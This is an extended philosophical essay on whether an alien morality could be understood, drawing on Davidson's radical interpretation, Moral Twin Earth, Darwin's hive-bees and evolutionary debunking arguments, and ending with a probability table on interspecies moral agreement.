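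Davidson therefore treats total failures of translation separately from partial ones. To make sense of a total failure, we would need a way to recognise something as a language without translating any of it. One proposal is that a language is something that organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and a language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in the world. Once we can tell which things it picks out, we have begun to translate it.

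Another proposal is that a language fits the evidence of the senses. Davidson thinks this means that the sentences its speakers accept are mostly true, so a wholly alien outlook would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that we can understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say that it is true if snow is white, which translates it. This step is easier to resist than the others, because we seem to understand what it means for a stranger to have said something true even when we have no idea what they said.

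### Radical interpretation and charity

The rest of Davidson's case depends on how anyone can understand an unknown language. Radical interpretation means working out what speakers mean and believe from their behaviour, without a dictionary or shared history. Davidson developed the idea from the work of his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's example, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and when an owl does, and noting whether the speaker agrees.

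However long she continues, "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" will fit the answers equally well, because nobody sees a rabbit without also seeing parts of one. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation uniquely correct. Davidson also accepted that rival interpretations will always remain. In this debate, understanding an alien never requires finding a single right translation.

Meaning and belief are harder to work out, because each depends on the other. Davidson's example involves ketches and yawls, two kinds of sailing boat that differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. You and a friend see a ketch, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken it for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You assume that he can see what is in front of him, and you work out what he means from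 that.

A radical interpreter faces this problem with every sentence at once. She can observe which sentences the speakers accept and when, but she doesn't know what the sentences mean or what the speakers believe. Davidson's solution is to hold belief fixed and work out meaning from there. She assumes that the speakers mostly accept sentences when she would judge them true, and matches each sentence with the circumstances in which they accept it. As the interpretation improves, she can start attributing mistakes to them, preferably ones she can explain.

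This is the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must take speakers to be mostly right and reasonable in order to understand them at all. If she assumed that they were usually wrong, the fact that they said "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appeared would give her no reason to think the word was about rabbits. Charity in this sense has little to do with kindness, and Davidson writes that it "is forced on us".

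If the interpreter succeeds, she will find that the speakers agree with her about a great deal. If she fails completely, she will have no grounds for attributing any particular belief to them, or even for thinking that their noises are speech. So we could never have evidence that an activity we couldn't interpret at all was a language or expressed a morality.

Davidson argued that if we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either. He therefore did not conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts.

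### What we could not recognise might still exist

In *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, Baldino (2007) accepts the principle of charity but denies that it rules out incommensurable outlooks. Charity forbids interpreting other people as wrong about nearly everything. But Kuhn's rival scientists fail to interpret each other at all, so they neither agree nor disagree. Charity may be necessary for understanding, but an interpreter may lack the concepts she needs to be charitable. For example, someone who knows nothing about cricket can watch a whole match and miss most of what a follower of the game sees.

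Baldino's remedy is to "go native", learning the other outlook from scratch as a child would, without translating it. On this view, a human who had lived among the Plutonians for years might understand their morality but be unable to explain it to anyone at home.

Davidson's defenders could answer that she can bring the Plutonian words into English. English had no word for "taboo" until Cook's expedition picked one up in Tonga in 1777, and English speakers now use it without difficulty. If she can teach us Plutonian moral terms, Plutonian can be translated into a slightly larger English. Whether the larger language still counts as ours seems to be a question of definition. In either case, people can learn the alien ethics, and the popular expectation is false.

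Some aliens might be too clever for us to understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They talk and reason, but will never grasp general relativity. They would be wrong to conclude that nothing lies beyond their understanding, and we may be in the same position relative to other minds.

A nine-year-old understands a good deal of what adults say, so the example describes only a partial failure of understanding. But a partial failure could matter a great deal in ethics. Most nine-year-olds know that a judge should not take bribes, but fewer could explain why even an honest judge should withdraw from a friend's trial. Alien ethics might have whole branches like this, where we could learn the rules but not understand their point.

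Davidson also needs a premise to get from "we could not recognise it as a language" to "it is not a language". *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020) examines one that he offered in his later work. When two people talk about a hedgehog in front of them, each responds both to the animal and to the other's response. Davidson called this triangulation, and he thought it helps to fix what their thoughts are about. He also thought that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the idea of being mistaken, and that it can get this idea only through communication. If so, anything with beliefs has a language, and because language is public, any other speaker could in principle interpret it.

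Ludwig doubts that thought requires language or communication. A solitary creature could discover a mistake by checking a calculation that had led it into trouble. Even if Davidson is right about triangulation, the Plutonians could triangulate with one another, which would make them interpretable by other Plutonians. They might talk in mixtures of scents that we could measure with instruments but whose patterns were too complicated for any human to learn.

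Davidson has therefore not shown that a wholly unintelligible ethics is impossible. But no observation could confirm a prediction that we will meet one, because even after a thousand years of failing to understand what we had found, we would not know whether it was an ethics, or whether it was about conduct at all.

### From shared beliefs to shared values

Davidson extended the argument to values because an interpreter cannot work out what people believe without working out what they want. Someone who leads his mother up a mountain may want to honour her or to get rid of her, depending on what he thinks will happen at the top. In his 1990s essay *The Objectivity of Values*, Davidson adds that we learn what speakers mean by "good" or "That was wrong" the same way we learn what they mean by "It's warm in here", by observing what they apply the words to. If some speakers' usage differs wildly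 from ours, we can always decide that they don't mean what we do.

Davidson concluded that people who understood one another fully and were right about all the non-evaluative facts should converge on their basic values, and that value judgements are true or false in much the way factual ones are. He did not expect these values to form a tidy system, since obligations can conflict. For example, someone who can save either of two children, but not both, ought to save each of them.

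Engel (2017), in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, points out that desires are a poorer basis for this argument than beliefs. If you believe that a cloud is passing over the sun, I can safely assume you believe that opaque things block light. But if you want an ice cream, I can infer very little about your other desires, including whether you want strawberry. The interpreter has to look at what people judge to be good instead, and Engel sees no guarantee that those judgements will converge.

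Lillehammer raises a more detailed objection in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, granting Davidson's theory of interpretation but questioning how much agreement it requires. Some norms seem unavoidable. We could not treat creatures as thinking agents unless their beliefs were mostly consistent, they generally used those beliefs to pursue what they wanted, and they tended to do what they judged best overall. But these norms have almost no moral content, so even a competent poisoner can satisfy them.

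Sharing a moral word doesn't guarantee much agreement either. Lillehammer observes that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. Davidson would reply that two people can only have a real dispute about justice if they share criteria for applying the word, and that those criteria will settle who is right once they have the facts.

Lillehammer gives three reasons to doubt this. First, applying shared criteria may require people to make value judgements. We may agree that a compliment is right only if it does the recipient good, but disagree about what is good for him. Second, a case that the criteria never covered may have more than one reasonable solution. Third, competent speakers often dispute the criteria themselves, as in arguments about taxation. Davidson conceded that fairness, justice and social welfare are remote from the values an interpreter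 has to rely on.

The principle of charity still leaves room for serious moral disagreement, as the well-fed species that abandons its old on a mountain shows. Its members look after their young, avoid fire and keep their promises, and an interpreter could use all of this to learn their language. She could then discover, consistently with the principle, that they think it a duty to abandon healthy parents. She would have to share some values with any aliens she understood, but the argument does not guarantee that these would include any of the ones we care about most.

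### Understanding a concept without accepting it

Some philosophers think that this interpreter could not understand the alien ethics while rejecting most of it. Susan Hurley used Davidson's argument to conclude that understanding an ethical outlook means believing that it is largely true. If she is right, anthropologists contradict themselves when they say they understand a people's morality and think it mostly mistaken.

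Gopal Sreenivasan defends the anthropologists in "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001). His argument concerns thick concepts, such as courage and cruelty, which describe and evaluate at the same time. They guide action, and the facts guide when they are applied, a description that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* takes from Bernard Williams. Sreenivasan imagines a language with many thick terms that are alien to the interpreter. She does not accept the evaluations built into these terms, so she could not interpret the speakers if she had to make them right by her own standards. But she can correctly state what would make their sentences true while believing that the sentences are false.

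For example, an outsider can understand the Hawaiian *kapu* without accepting it. She can learn that pork is *kapu* for women, and that calling it *kapu* implies that women have a sacred reason not to eat it. She can then predict who will refuse which food, and explain why, even if she denies that any such reason exists.

This seems right, though it is a weaker objection to Davidson than to Hurley. The outsider and the Hawaiians agree about pigs, bananas, who is a woman and who is eating. That may be all the agreement that charity requires, even if they don't agree about any *kapu*.

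New cases are harder for her. Suppose a ship brings a fruit that no Hawaiian has seen. To tell whether it is *kapu* for women, she may need to see what the existing prohibitions have in common, and only those who care about what *kapu* protects may be able to see it. John McDowell similarly thinks that creatures without our emotional nature could not grasp our moral concepts. Koons, in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, replies that one need not share our concerns to apply our concepts successfully, and that relativism would not follow even if sharing them were necessary. Actors and novelists routinely work out what people with different concerns would find insulting, but those people are human. We might be much worse at imagining what would insult a being that had never felt shame.

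### Captain Cook and the god Lono

Anthropologists have argued for decades about how to apply charity to the Hawaiians who met James Cook. In January 1779 Cook anchored at Kealakekua Bay during a festival for the god Lono. Hawaiians called him Lono, and priests led him through ceremonies. He sailed away in early February, but a damaged mast forced him back within days. On 14 February Hawaiians killed him after he tried to take their king hostage over a stolen boat.

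Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of the god Lono, and that his return at the wrong point in the ritual year helps explain his death. Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist, called this a European myth in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He thought the Hawaiians had made Cook a chief, since sensible people would have noticed that their supposed god spoke no Hawaiian. Sahlins answered in 1995 that this common sense was itself European. The Hawaiian word *akua*, usually translated as "god", could apply to some living chiefs, so calling a visitor Lono need not have been foolish.

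Obeyesekere and Sahlins both tried to interpret the Hawaiians as reasonable. Obeyesekere changed the belief he attributed to them, while Sahlins changed what he took their word to mean. This is the same choice an interpreter faces in the yawl example. Neither man thought the Hawaiians were impossible to understand. But Obeyesekere assumed that all humans share a standard of practical good sense, and an interpreter could not assume that aliens share even that.

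### Aliens with another word for "right"

Once an interpreter understands an alien moral word, she still has to decide whether to translate it as "right". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound other than H2O. When the inhabitants say "water", they mean their own liquid, so they are not disagreeing with us if they deny that "water" is H2O.

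Richard Boyd and some other moral realists think moral words work in a similar way, and refer to whatever property causally regulates their use. Horgan and Timmons tested this theory by imagining a planet whose inhabitants use moral words as we do, except that a different property regulates the use of those words.

Suppose the species on the mountain has a word, "tesk". Its members teach their children to do what is tesk, feel guilty when they don't, and treat what is tesk as settling what to do. They apply the word to keeping promises and feeding the young, as we apply "right", but also to leaving healthy parents on the mountain. Suppose too that our use of "right" is regulated, roughly, by what makes everyone's life go well, and their use of "tesk" by what keeps the community young.

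On Boyd's theory, "Leaving him is tesk" is then true and "Leaving him is right" is false, but the two do not conflict. In the same way, an American who says that a football is pointed at the ends and a Briton who says that a football is round can both be telling the truth.

If a human visitor and an alien daughter stood at the foot of the mountain with the daughter's father, the daughter would say that taking him up is tesk, and the visitor would say that it is wrong. Telling them that they mean different things would not end the argument, because they would still have to decide what to do with the father. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the two really disagree, that we should translate "tesk" as "right", and that the causal theory is therefore mistaken about moral words.

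The theory's defenders can reply that people may be in conflict without contradicting each other. Two passengers who want the last seat on a train have incompatible aims, but neither has to believe anything false. In the same way, the visitor and the daughter may disagree about what to do while both speak the truth.

Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, shows that the theory's opponents can give up the claim about disagreement and still object. A person can know what causally regulates a moral concept without knowing the moral truth. The daughter might learn that "tesk" tracks the youth of the community and still wonder whether she ought to leave her father.

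Charity does not settle the translation, because philosophers disagree about what it should maximise. On one version, the correct interpretation gives people as many true beliefs as possible, within certain limits. An interpreter who thinks that abandoning healthy parents is wrong would then have some reason not to translate "tesk" as "right", since that would make the aliens mistaken. Dogramaci (2021) criticises Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street for relying on a theory of this kind when they argue from moral disagreement to relativism. He argues that moral disagreement does not help sceptics on some of the most influential theories of what fixes the content of a thought. Robert Williams proposes maximising rationality instead and argues that this leaves real moral disagreement, but Dogramaci rejects his argument too.

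Matti Eklund takes the problem further in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He asks whether there could be alternative normative concepts, which guide action exactly as ours do but apply to different things. Suppose there could, and the daughter, who has learned both languages, wants to know which word to live by. If she asks what it would be right to do, the answer supports living by "right", and if she asks what it would be tesk to do, the answer supports living by "tesk". She has no neutral word with which to ask. A realist who hoped that reality itself favoured one way of living would find this disturbing.

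Such a realist could say instead that a word's role in guiding action fixes what it refers to. "Tesk" and "right" would then refer to the same property, and either the daughter or the visitor would be wrong about the father. Eklund takes this possibility seriously, but there is no generally accepted explanation of how a role could fix a reference. Lillehammer raises much the same difficulty with two people who use "justice" by different criteria. Even if we decide that they have separate concepts, they still need to choose which one to act on.

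The visitor and the daughter disagree about what to do. Whether either has a false belief depends on how moral words refer, which is unsettled. If neither does, the aliens could not correct our beliefs about what is right, but they could still show us another way to decide how to live. Either way, we can understand their ethics, since we had to understand "tesk" before we could ask whether to translate it as "right".

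### Signals without shared surroundings

Quine's translator could see the same rabbit as the speaker and could ask about the owl. Astronomers who received a signal would have neither advantage. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that exchanging signals alone cannot produce meaningful communication. On the view of language they adopt, an utterance gets its meaning from its use in a context, so learning an unknown language requires interacting with its speakers and observing what they do with their words. They also argue that this failure to communicate could lead to a Hobbesian trap.

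Astronomers usually answer that mathematics can replace shared surroundings. Whyte's *Mathematical SETIbacks* describes how the designers of the 1974 Arecibo message relied on this. They sent 1,679 binary digits, a number that is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. A recipient who noticed this could arrange the digits in 73 rows of 23 to form a picture, which includes a human figure and a radio telescope. Arranging them in 23 rows of 73 produces a meaningless pattern.

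The scheme assumes the recipients have our concept of a prime number. Whyte argues that mathematicians could have developed the concept differently, so aliens might have a concept of prime numbers and still fail to decode the message. They would also need to recognise a few dozen squares as a picture of a person. Even if they did both, they would learn only that someone on Earth can do arithmetic and draw, which is roughly what such messages are meant to show.

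The mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to go further in 1960 with Lincos, a language for messages to other planets. After teaching arithmetic, a Lincos message would present conversations in which one character sets another a problem and judges the answer with a word for "good" or "bad". These conversations are an ingenious substitute for watching people talk. But a recipient would learn "good" as a judgement on mathematical answers, and would still know little about what humans think of abandoning their parents.

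Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis may overstate their case. We and the aliens can observe some of the same stars, and the aliens could send many examples of how they use their words. Suppose they sent us ten thousand short films of themselves dealing with one another, each followed by one of two symbols, and we managed to play them. We might guess that the symbols meant "right" and "wrong", but they could also mean "legal" and "illegal", or "polite" and "rude", and many of the films would fit all three guesses.

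A translator who met the aliens in person could act out a new case and see which symbol they chose. By radio, an answer would take more than eight years from the nearest star, and two thousand from a civilisation a thousand light-years away. We could send thousands of questions at once, but we could not choose the next batch until the answers to the first had arrived.

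## Darwin's hive-bees: a morality from a different evolution

An interpreter who had learned an alien ethics might find it horrifying. Charles Darwin imagined one such ethics in *The Descent of Man* (1871), his book on human evolution. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Its instincts would make it enjoy company and help its companions. With a good memory, it would also keep comparing its past actions and motives. Hunger is hard to recall after a meal, but the social instinct is always present, so an animal that had taken a companion's food would feel miserable later. Language would let the group tell each member how to behave, and habit would make obedience easier.

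This account does not determine what the conscience would demand. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, Darwin writes, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. (In real hives, workers drive the males out to die in autumn, and a queen may kill daughters who could replace her.) A worker who spared her brother out of a passing fondness would presumably feel guilty.

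Two of his contemporaries objected, and Darwin answered them in a footnote to a later edition. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had used infanticide to limit theirs. They disagreed about whether intelligence would change the bees' values or only make them feel guilty for falling short of them. The writer Frances Power Cobbe worried more about humans, and thought that general acceptance of Darwin's theory of ethics would sound the "knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so fragile.

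### Ruse and Wilson's repugnant species

In a 1985 essay, the philosopher Michael Ruse asked, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" On the theory he held at the time, the answer would depend on how the Andromedans had evolved. If they released eggs and sperm into the sea, as many fish do, they might have no act that a rule against rape could forbid. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, calls objective morality "a kind of collective illusion". He argues that selection favoured ancestors who believed in objective duties, because they could cooperate without calculating what each favour would bring them.

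Ruse then wrote *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986) with the biologist Edward O. Wilson, an authority on ants. They find it easy to imagine an intelligent species that sincerely approves of cannibalism, incest, killing one's parents and eating one another's faeces. Many animals do some of these things. Ruse and Wilson argue that if humans had evolved from a different stock, we might do them too and feel certain that we were right.

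Their explanation relies on what they call epigenetic rules, inherited biases in the way a mind develops. For example, children who grow up in close contact before the age of about six rarely feel sexually attracted to each other as adults. This was true even of unrelated children raised together in Israeli kibbutzim, and in Chinese households that raised a son with his future wife. Ruse and Wilson think that the bias evolved because the children of siblings are more often ill or disabled, and that societies then turned the aversion into a moral rule. A species that suffered no harm from inbreeding would have had no pressure to evolve the aversion.

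On this theory, some features of morality should be more widespread than others. Ruse and Wilson trace human cooperation to two mechanisms. In kin selection, a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry copies of it. In reciprocal altruism, an animal helps others that are likely to help it later. Ruse argues that in humans these mechanisms have produced a stronger sense of duty towards one's own children than towards strangers, and a concern for fairness. Neither mechanism is limited to primates, so Andromedans who lived in groups would presumably have some sense of obligation, and perhaps something like fairness.

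He expects the rest to vary, and seems to have become bolder about this over time. In 1984 he thought that selection had given us a bias towards believing that 2 + 2 = 4, since creatures who believed otherwise would have left fewer descendants. In *Klaatu Barada Nikto*, Ruse (2015) discusses a 1951 film whose alien could pass for a human, and concludes that real aliens might differ from us considerably, even in mathematics and logic.

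Ruse and Wilson also claim that one species' ethical code "cannot be translated into that of another". If they mean that we could not understand the code, they go too far, since they have just told us in English what the aliens approve of. They may instead mean that knowing why aliens eat their parents would give a human no reason to do the same. That is more plausible, and on that reading their aliens are much easier to understand than Davidson's Plutonians.

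### What evolution rules out

Ruse and Wilson describe their aliens in a sentence or two, so it is hard to tell whether such a species could exist. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, argues that we can learn about our own morality from imaginary aliens only if we know their circumstances in some detail and they could exist in a universe like ours. He borrows the architect Adolf Loos's story of a saddler who, when a professor shows him an original design for a saddle, replies that he would be just as imaginative if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather.

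Kracher applies the test to two novels by C. S. Lewis, *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938) and *Perelandra* (1943), whose aliens have never fallen into sin. The three intelligent species on Lewis's Mars have enough of everything and never produce more children than they can feed. On Venus, his human hero eats a delicious fruit and, though no longer hungry, feels tempted to eat another just to repeat the pleasure. Lewis suggests that this urge may be the root of all evil, and his aliens are free of it.

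Kracher replies that no such species could have evolved. Natural selection requires more offspring than can survive, and where food can be stored, selection tends to favour animals that hoard it, as squirrels do. Reason probably develops slowly, so a species could not reason its way out of these habits all at once, let alone without frustration.

This is a good objection to aliens who have never been tempted, but it doesn't rule out aliens who have learned to behave like Lewis's Martians. Humans evolved by the same process as squirrels, yet fertility in more than half the world's countries is now below replacement level. Natural selection alone does not make every species hostile. Ruse and Wilson point out that animals can out-reproduce others by avoiding predators, breeding more efficiently or cooperating better.

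Evolution also rules out some values, because they would quickly eliminate any creature that held them. Street's examples include the views that a threat to one's life is a reason to seek it out, that one should harm those who have treated one well, and that altruists deserve punishment. A species that generally held such views would be as impossible as Lewis's Martians. Evolution does not rule out the values of Darwin's bees, because hives that evict their males every autumn have survived for millions of years.

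The historian of science Robert Richards thinks the limits are much tighter. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, he agrees with Darwin that our moral capacity evolved, but argues that our moral judgements are objective and bind everyone. He thinks a radically different moral system is impossible, and that we cannot even coherently conceive of one.

This seems to contradict Ruse and Wilson outright, but much depends on what counts as radically different. In a 1986 defence of evolutionary ethics, Richards argued that acting for the good of the community is simply what we mean by acting morally. If he still relies on that idea, beings with no concern for their community would have no morality at all, rather than a strange one. The hive-bees would still count as moral. When Cobbe complained that they reversed the principles of social duty, Darwin answered that bees had acquired their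 instincts for the good of the community. Richards could therefore accept the bees and say that they apply our principle in other circumstances, though applying it would still involve killing their brothers.

Holmes Rolston, an environmental philosopher, expects more specific agreement. He thinks keeping promises, telling the truth and not stealing may be duties wherever there are moral agents, though the details will depend on how those agents live. A species without sexes, for example, would need no sexual ethics. Human brains evolved on one planet and still discovered relativity, which holds everywhere, so Rolston asks why ethicists could not make similar discoveries.

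Physicists can test relativity against clocks and starlight, but it is unclear what could test a rule against theft. The bees also make that rule look less universal. Members of a colony share their honey, so they have little need for a rule against stealing from one another, and strong colonies often rob weak ones. Intelligent bees might regard taking honey from their own colony as normal and robbing another as good management. Rolston is surely right that we would condemn aliens who enslaved us, and consider them morally backward if they could not see why, but they might judge us the same way.

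### Kin, partners and strangers

Whatever aliens owe to each other, we would like to know whether they would owe us anything. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when kin selection favours helping. If *r* measures how closely two animals are related, *b* is the benefit to the one that receives help and *c* is the cost to the helper, a gene for helping can spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

Full siblings in a species like ours have an *r* of ½, so natural selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. But care for kin does not guarantee kindness to brothers. A worker bee is about as closely related to her brothers as to most of her sisters, because the queen mates with a dozen or more males. Her brothers, however, do no work in the hive and have no queens to mate with until spring. Keeping them alive until then would use honey that the colony needs and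 bring little benefit, so the same rule that leads workers to raise their sisters also leads them to evict their brothers.

Beings with a separate origin would have an *r* of zero with us, so kin selection would give them no reason to help humans, however small the sacrifice. Reciprocity might give them one. Helping a stranger is worthwhile if the chance of a return, multiplied by its value, exceeds what the helper gives up. A civilisation that traded with us regularly might come to feel bound to treat us fairly. But we would probably have little to offer a civilisation millions of years ahead of ours, and a distant one might take thousands of years to return a favour.

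Darwin noticed a similar limit in social animals, whose sympathy, he writes, extends only to members of the same group, not to the whole species. Ruse thinks humans stop feeling obliged to people who never give anything back, and come to regard them as sick or as monsters. On his account, a morality that had evolved in this way could be sincerely held and demanding, yet include no duties to us.

Human morality reaches further than this in practice. People adopt unrelated children, send money to famine victims, and campaign to save whales. Rolston thinks that advantage to one's own group cannot explain such concern, or the missions of the world religions to all peoples. An evolutionary theorist could answer that our feelings take less effort than calculation but are less accurate, so they often respond to beings who will never repay us. Or people may have extended their concern through reasoning,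 after noticing that the arguments they used with their neighbours applied equally well to foreigners.

It is hard to say how many alien moralities would spread in the same way. Humans can pity anything with large eyes and a plaintive cry. Honeybee guards recognise members of their colony largely by smell, and attack intruders. If an alien's sense of duty depended as strictly on a chemical signal, no human would trigger it, and only argument could extend its morality to us.

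### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Cobbe was afraid of what the bees might do to human confidence. Sharon Street turned that kind of worry into an argument against moral realism. Street aims it at realism about value in general, which extends moral realism to all claims about what is good or what we have reason to do. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
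2. If there are independent truths about value, either this influence had no connection with them, or selection favoured ancestors who could grasp them.
3. If there was no connection, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. The claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped these truths is poor science.
5. Realists therefore have no good account of how our values are related to the truths they believe in.

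Street's evidence that selection influenced human values is that people in very different cultures tend to value survival, put their own children before strangers, and think they should return favours. These are roughly the values one would expect selection to favour, and chimpanzees show simpler versions of some of them. She thinks selection worked on basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, rather than on beliefs, and that humans later put similar tendencies into words. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and makes her conclusion conditional on the outline being right.

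If selection had no connection with independent truths about value, it would be remarkable luck if our values matched them. Street compares this to a drifting boat happening to reach Bermuda. Realists can avoid relying on luck by saying that our ancestors survived because they could perceive what was really valuable. Street thinks this scientific hypothesis has a better rival. On her account, parents who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants because the feeling made them do it, whether or not it was true. This explanation needs no independent truths, and it makes clear why the feeling helped.

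The bees illustrate her point. The same rival explanation accounts for a human who thinks she must protect her brother and a bee who thinks she must kill hers, because it only has to allow for their different circumstances. A realist who thinks selection led humans to the truth has to explain why it led the bees away from it.

Street solves this by giving up the independent truths. If what is valuable for a creature depends on what it already values, it is no surprise that evolved creatures are often right about it. But on this view a bee could be right to kill her brother, and a perfectly consistent tyrant might have no reason to give up tyranny.

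### How realists reply

Some realists accept that selection and moral truth are connected, but say that the connection is indirect. David Enoch, for instance, assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so on this assumption it would also have pushed those values towards the truth. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers separately what follows if a claim about value is true and what follows if it is false. If pleasure is usually good, selection has led us towards the truth by making us enjoy and value it. If it is not, our values are badly wrong, but realists should accept this as bad news about us, not as a refutation of realism. Either way, he argues, Street's dilemma creates no new problem for realists.

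The reply succeeds in defending realism, but it does less to support confidence in our own values. To know which case we are in, we need to know whether pleasure is good, and our belief that it is good is one of the beliefs under suspicion. A critic will say that we can't use it. A realist can answer that without any beliefs about value, we couldn't tell that selection had led us astray, because we wouldn't know which beliefs we should have ended up with. Neither side has found a rule for what we may assume that the other side accepts.

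Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Most philosophers in this debate reject that view, but he argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. His view would save realism more directly, but it makes the bees harder to explain, unless killing a brother is right for creatures who live as they do.

Ruse has a related argument that realists can answer more easily. He imagines two universes that are alike except that only one contains an objective morality. Humans evolve in both and believe exactly the same things. Ruse concludes that objective morality is redundant, and he thinks no real morality could be redundant. Most realists deny that there could be two such universes. On their view, if a murder in one universe matches a murder in the other in every detail, both are wrong or neither is.

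A different reply concerns how people form moral beliefs. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, examines the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that we would not hold a belief if it were false. A woman who reads 70 degrees on a working thermometer has a sensitive belief, because a colder room would have given a different reading. A doting mother's belief that her son did well is not sensitive, because she would admire whatever he did. Our moral beliefs look like the mother's, since selection would have given us the same feelings even if the moral truths had been different.

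Bogardus answers that this follows only if all our moral judgements depend on something like a feeling that selection gave us. Some philosophers think we can also see directly, by rational insight, that an act is wrong. On their view, the origin of our feelings doesn't show whether beliefs that don't rest on those feelings are true. But a hive-bee philosopher could also claim to see directly that she must kill her brothers, and we would need some way to tell her insight from ours.

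### Contingency and disagreement

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the usual argument that we should distrust our moral beliefs because selection did not aim at truth. He thinks a better argument starts from accidents of ancestry. A whale's horizontal tail moves up and down because whales descend from land mammals whose spines bent that way, while most fish swing their tails from side to side. Both designs work, and neither is the correct way to swim. If parts of our morality are like the whale's tail, we hold them because of our ancestry, and another lineage might have solved the same problems with other values.

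People often feel uneasy when they learn that they would have had different beliefs if they had come from a different background. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that if this unease ever gives us a reason to doubt a belief, it does so because of disagreement. For example, if it matters that I would have been a Hindu had I grown up in Varanasi, that is because it draws my attention to people who disagree with me and may be just as likely to be right. He argues that his proposal can also accommodate cases that seem to involve no actual disagreement.

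Bogardus rejects the familiar debunking arguments but thinks one based on symmetry succeeds. If beings who had evolved differently would trust their moral feelings just as we trust ours, we need some reason to think that ours are the reliable ones. He argues that naturalists, who believe that nature is all there is, must therefore abandon moral realism, accept a power of rational insight that fits badly with their view of nature, or give up naturalism.

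Mogensen and Bogardus think the bees' disagreement with us matters more than the natural selection that would have produced it. If every intelligent species in the universe had evolved to hate cruelty, we could still ask whether selection had misled them all, but there would be no dissenting species to raise the question.

Doubt of this kind might also change how people behave, as Cobbe expected. Ruse and Wilson are more reassuring, arguing that moral rules vary between species but hardly at all between individuals within a species, so learning about the aliens' ethics would give a person no more freedom to choose a code. But two years earlier Ruse had written that without a belief in objective morality nobody would help anyone, and society would collapse. If that were true, aliens who made it obvious that morality was an illusion would be very dangerous. The milder prediction fits the evidence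 better, because many philosophers since Darwin's time have given up objective morality and seem to keep their promises about as often as their colleagues.

### What a meeting would add

Meeting the bees may seem to add little, since we can already imagine them. Thomas Kelly has argued that whether anyone actually disagrees with us can be a matter of luck. If a tyrant killed everyone who held a certain view, that would not give the survivors a reason to reject it. Likewise, finding aliens who accept the arguments for killing brothers would not make those arguments any better or worse.

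But imagining a species that rejects our morality gives us little reason to doubt it. We can also imagine a being who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and we don't doubt arithmetic as a result. A real species would show that its morality could evolve, survive and withstand whatever reflection its members had given it. Ruse and Wilson couldn't establish any of this by describing an imaginary species. We could also see how well the members of a real species reasoned about other subjects. If they understood physics better than we do, it would be harder to dismiss their ethics as the product of poor thinking.

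Real aliens might also settle the argument between Darwin and Sidgwick. Kracher observes that imaginary aliens "obligingly implement the philosophical position of whoever invents them". Sidgwick's superior bee, for example, becomes gentler because Sidgwick expects her to. A real civilisation might have records of what its members believed ten thousand years ago, and we could use them to find out whether reasoning had led its members to stop killing their brothers or to do it more thoroughly.

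### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Suppose we meet an alien species and ask whether individuals should repay those who have helped them. Consider three explanations of its view and ours. Both species may be tracking a moral truth, both may have faced the same selection pressures, or each may have arrived at its view by a separate accident of history. Suppose we give these explanations starting probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent respectively.

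Suppose the chance of agreement is 80 per cent if both species track the truth, 80 per cent if both evolved in groups where returning favours was advantageous, and 20 per cent if their views are accidents. To update, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of what we observed, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. For agreement, the products are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.08, which add up to 0.56. The probability that both species track the truth is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.56, or about 29 per cent. For disagreement, the chances are 20, 20 and 80 per cent, and the same method gives the last row.

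| | Both track a moral truth | Same selection pressures | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After agreement | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| After disagreement | 9% | 18% | 73% |

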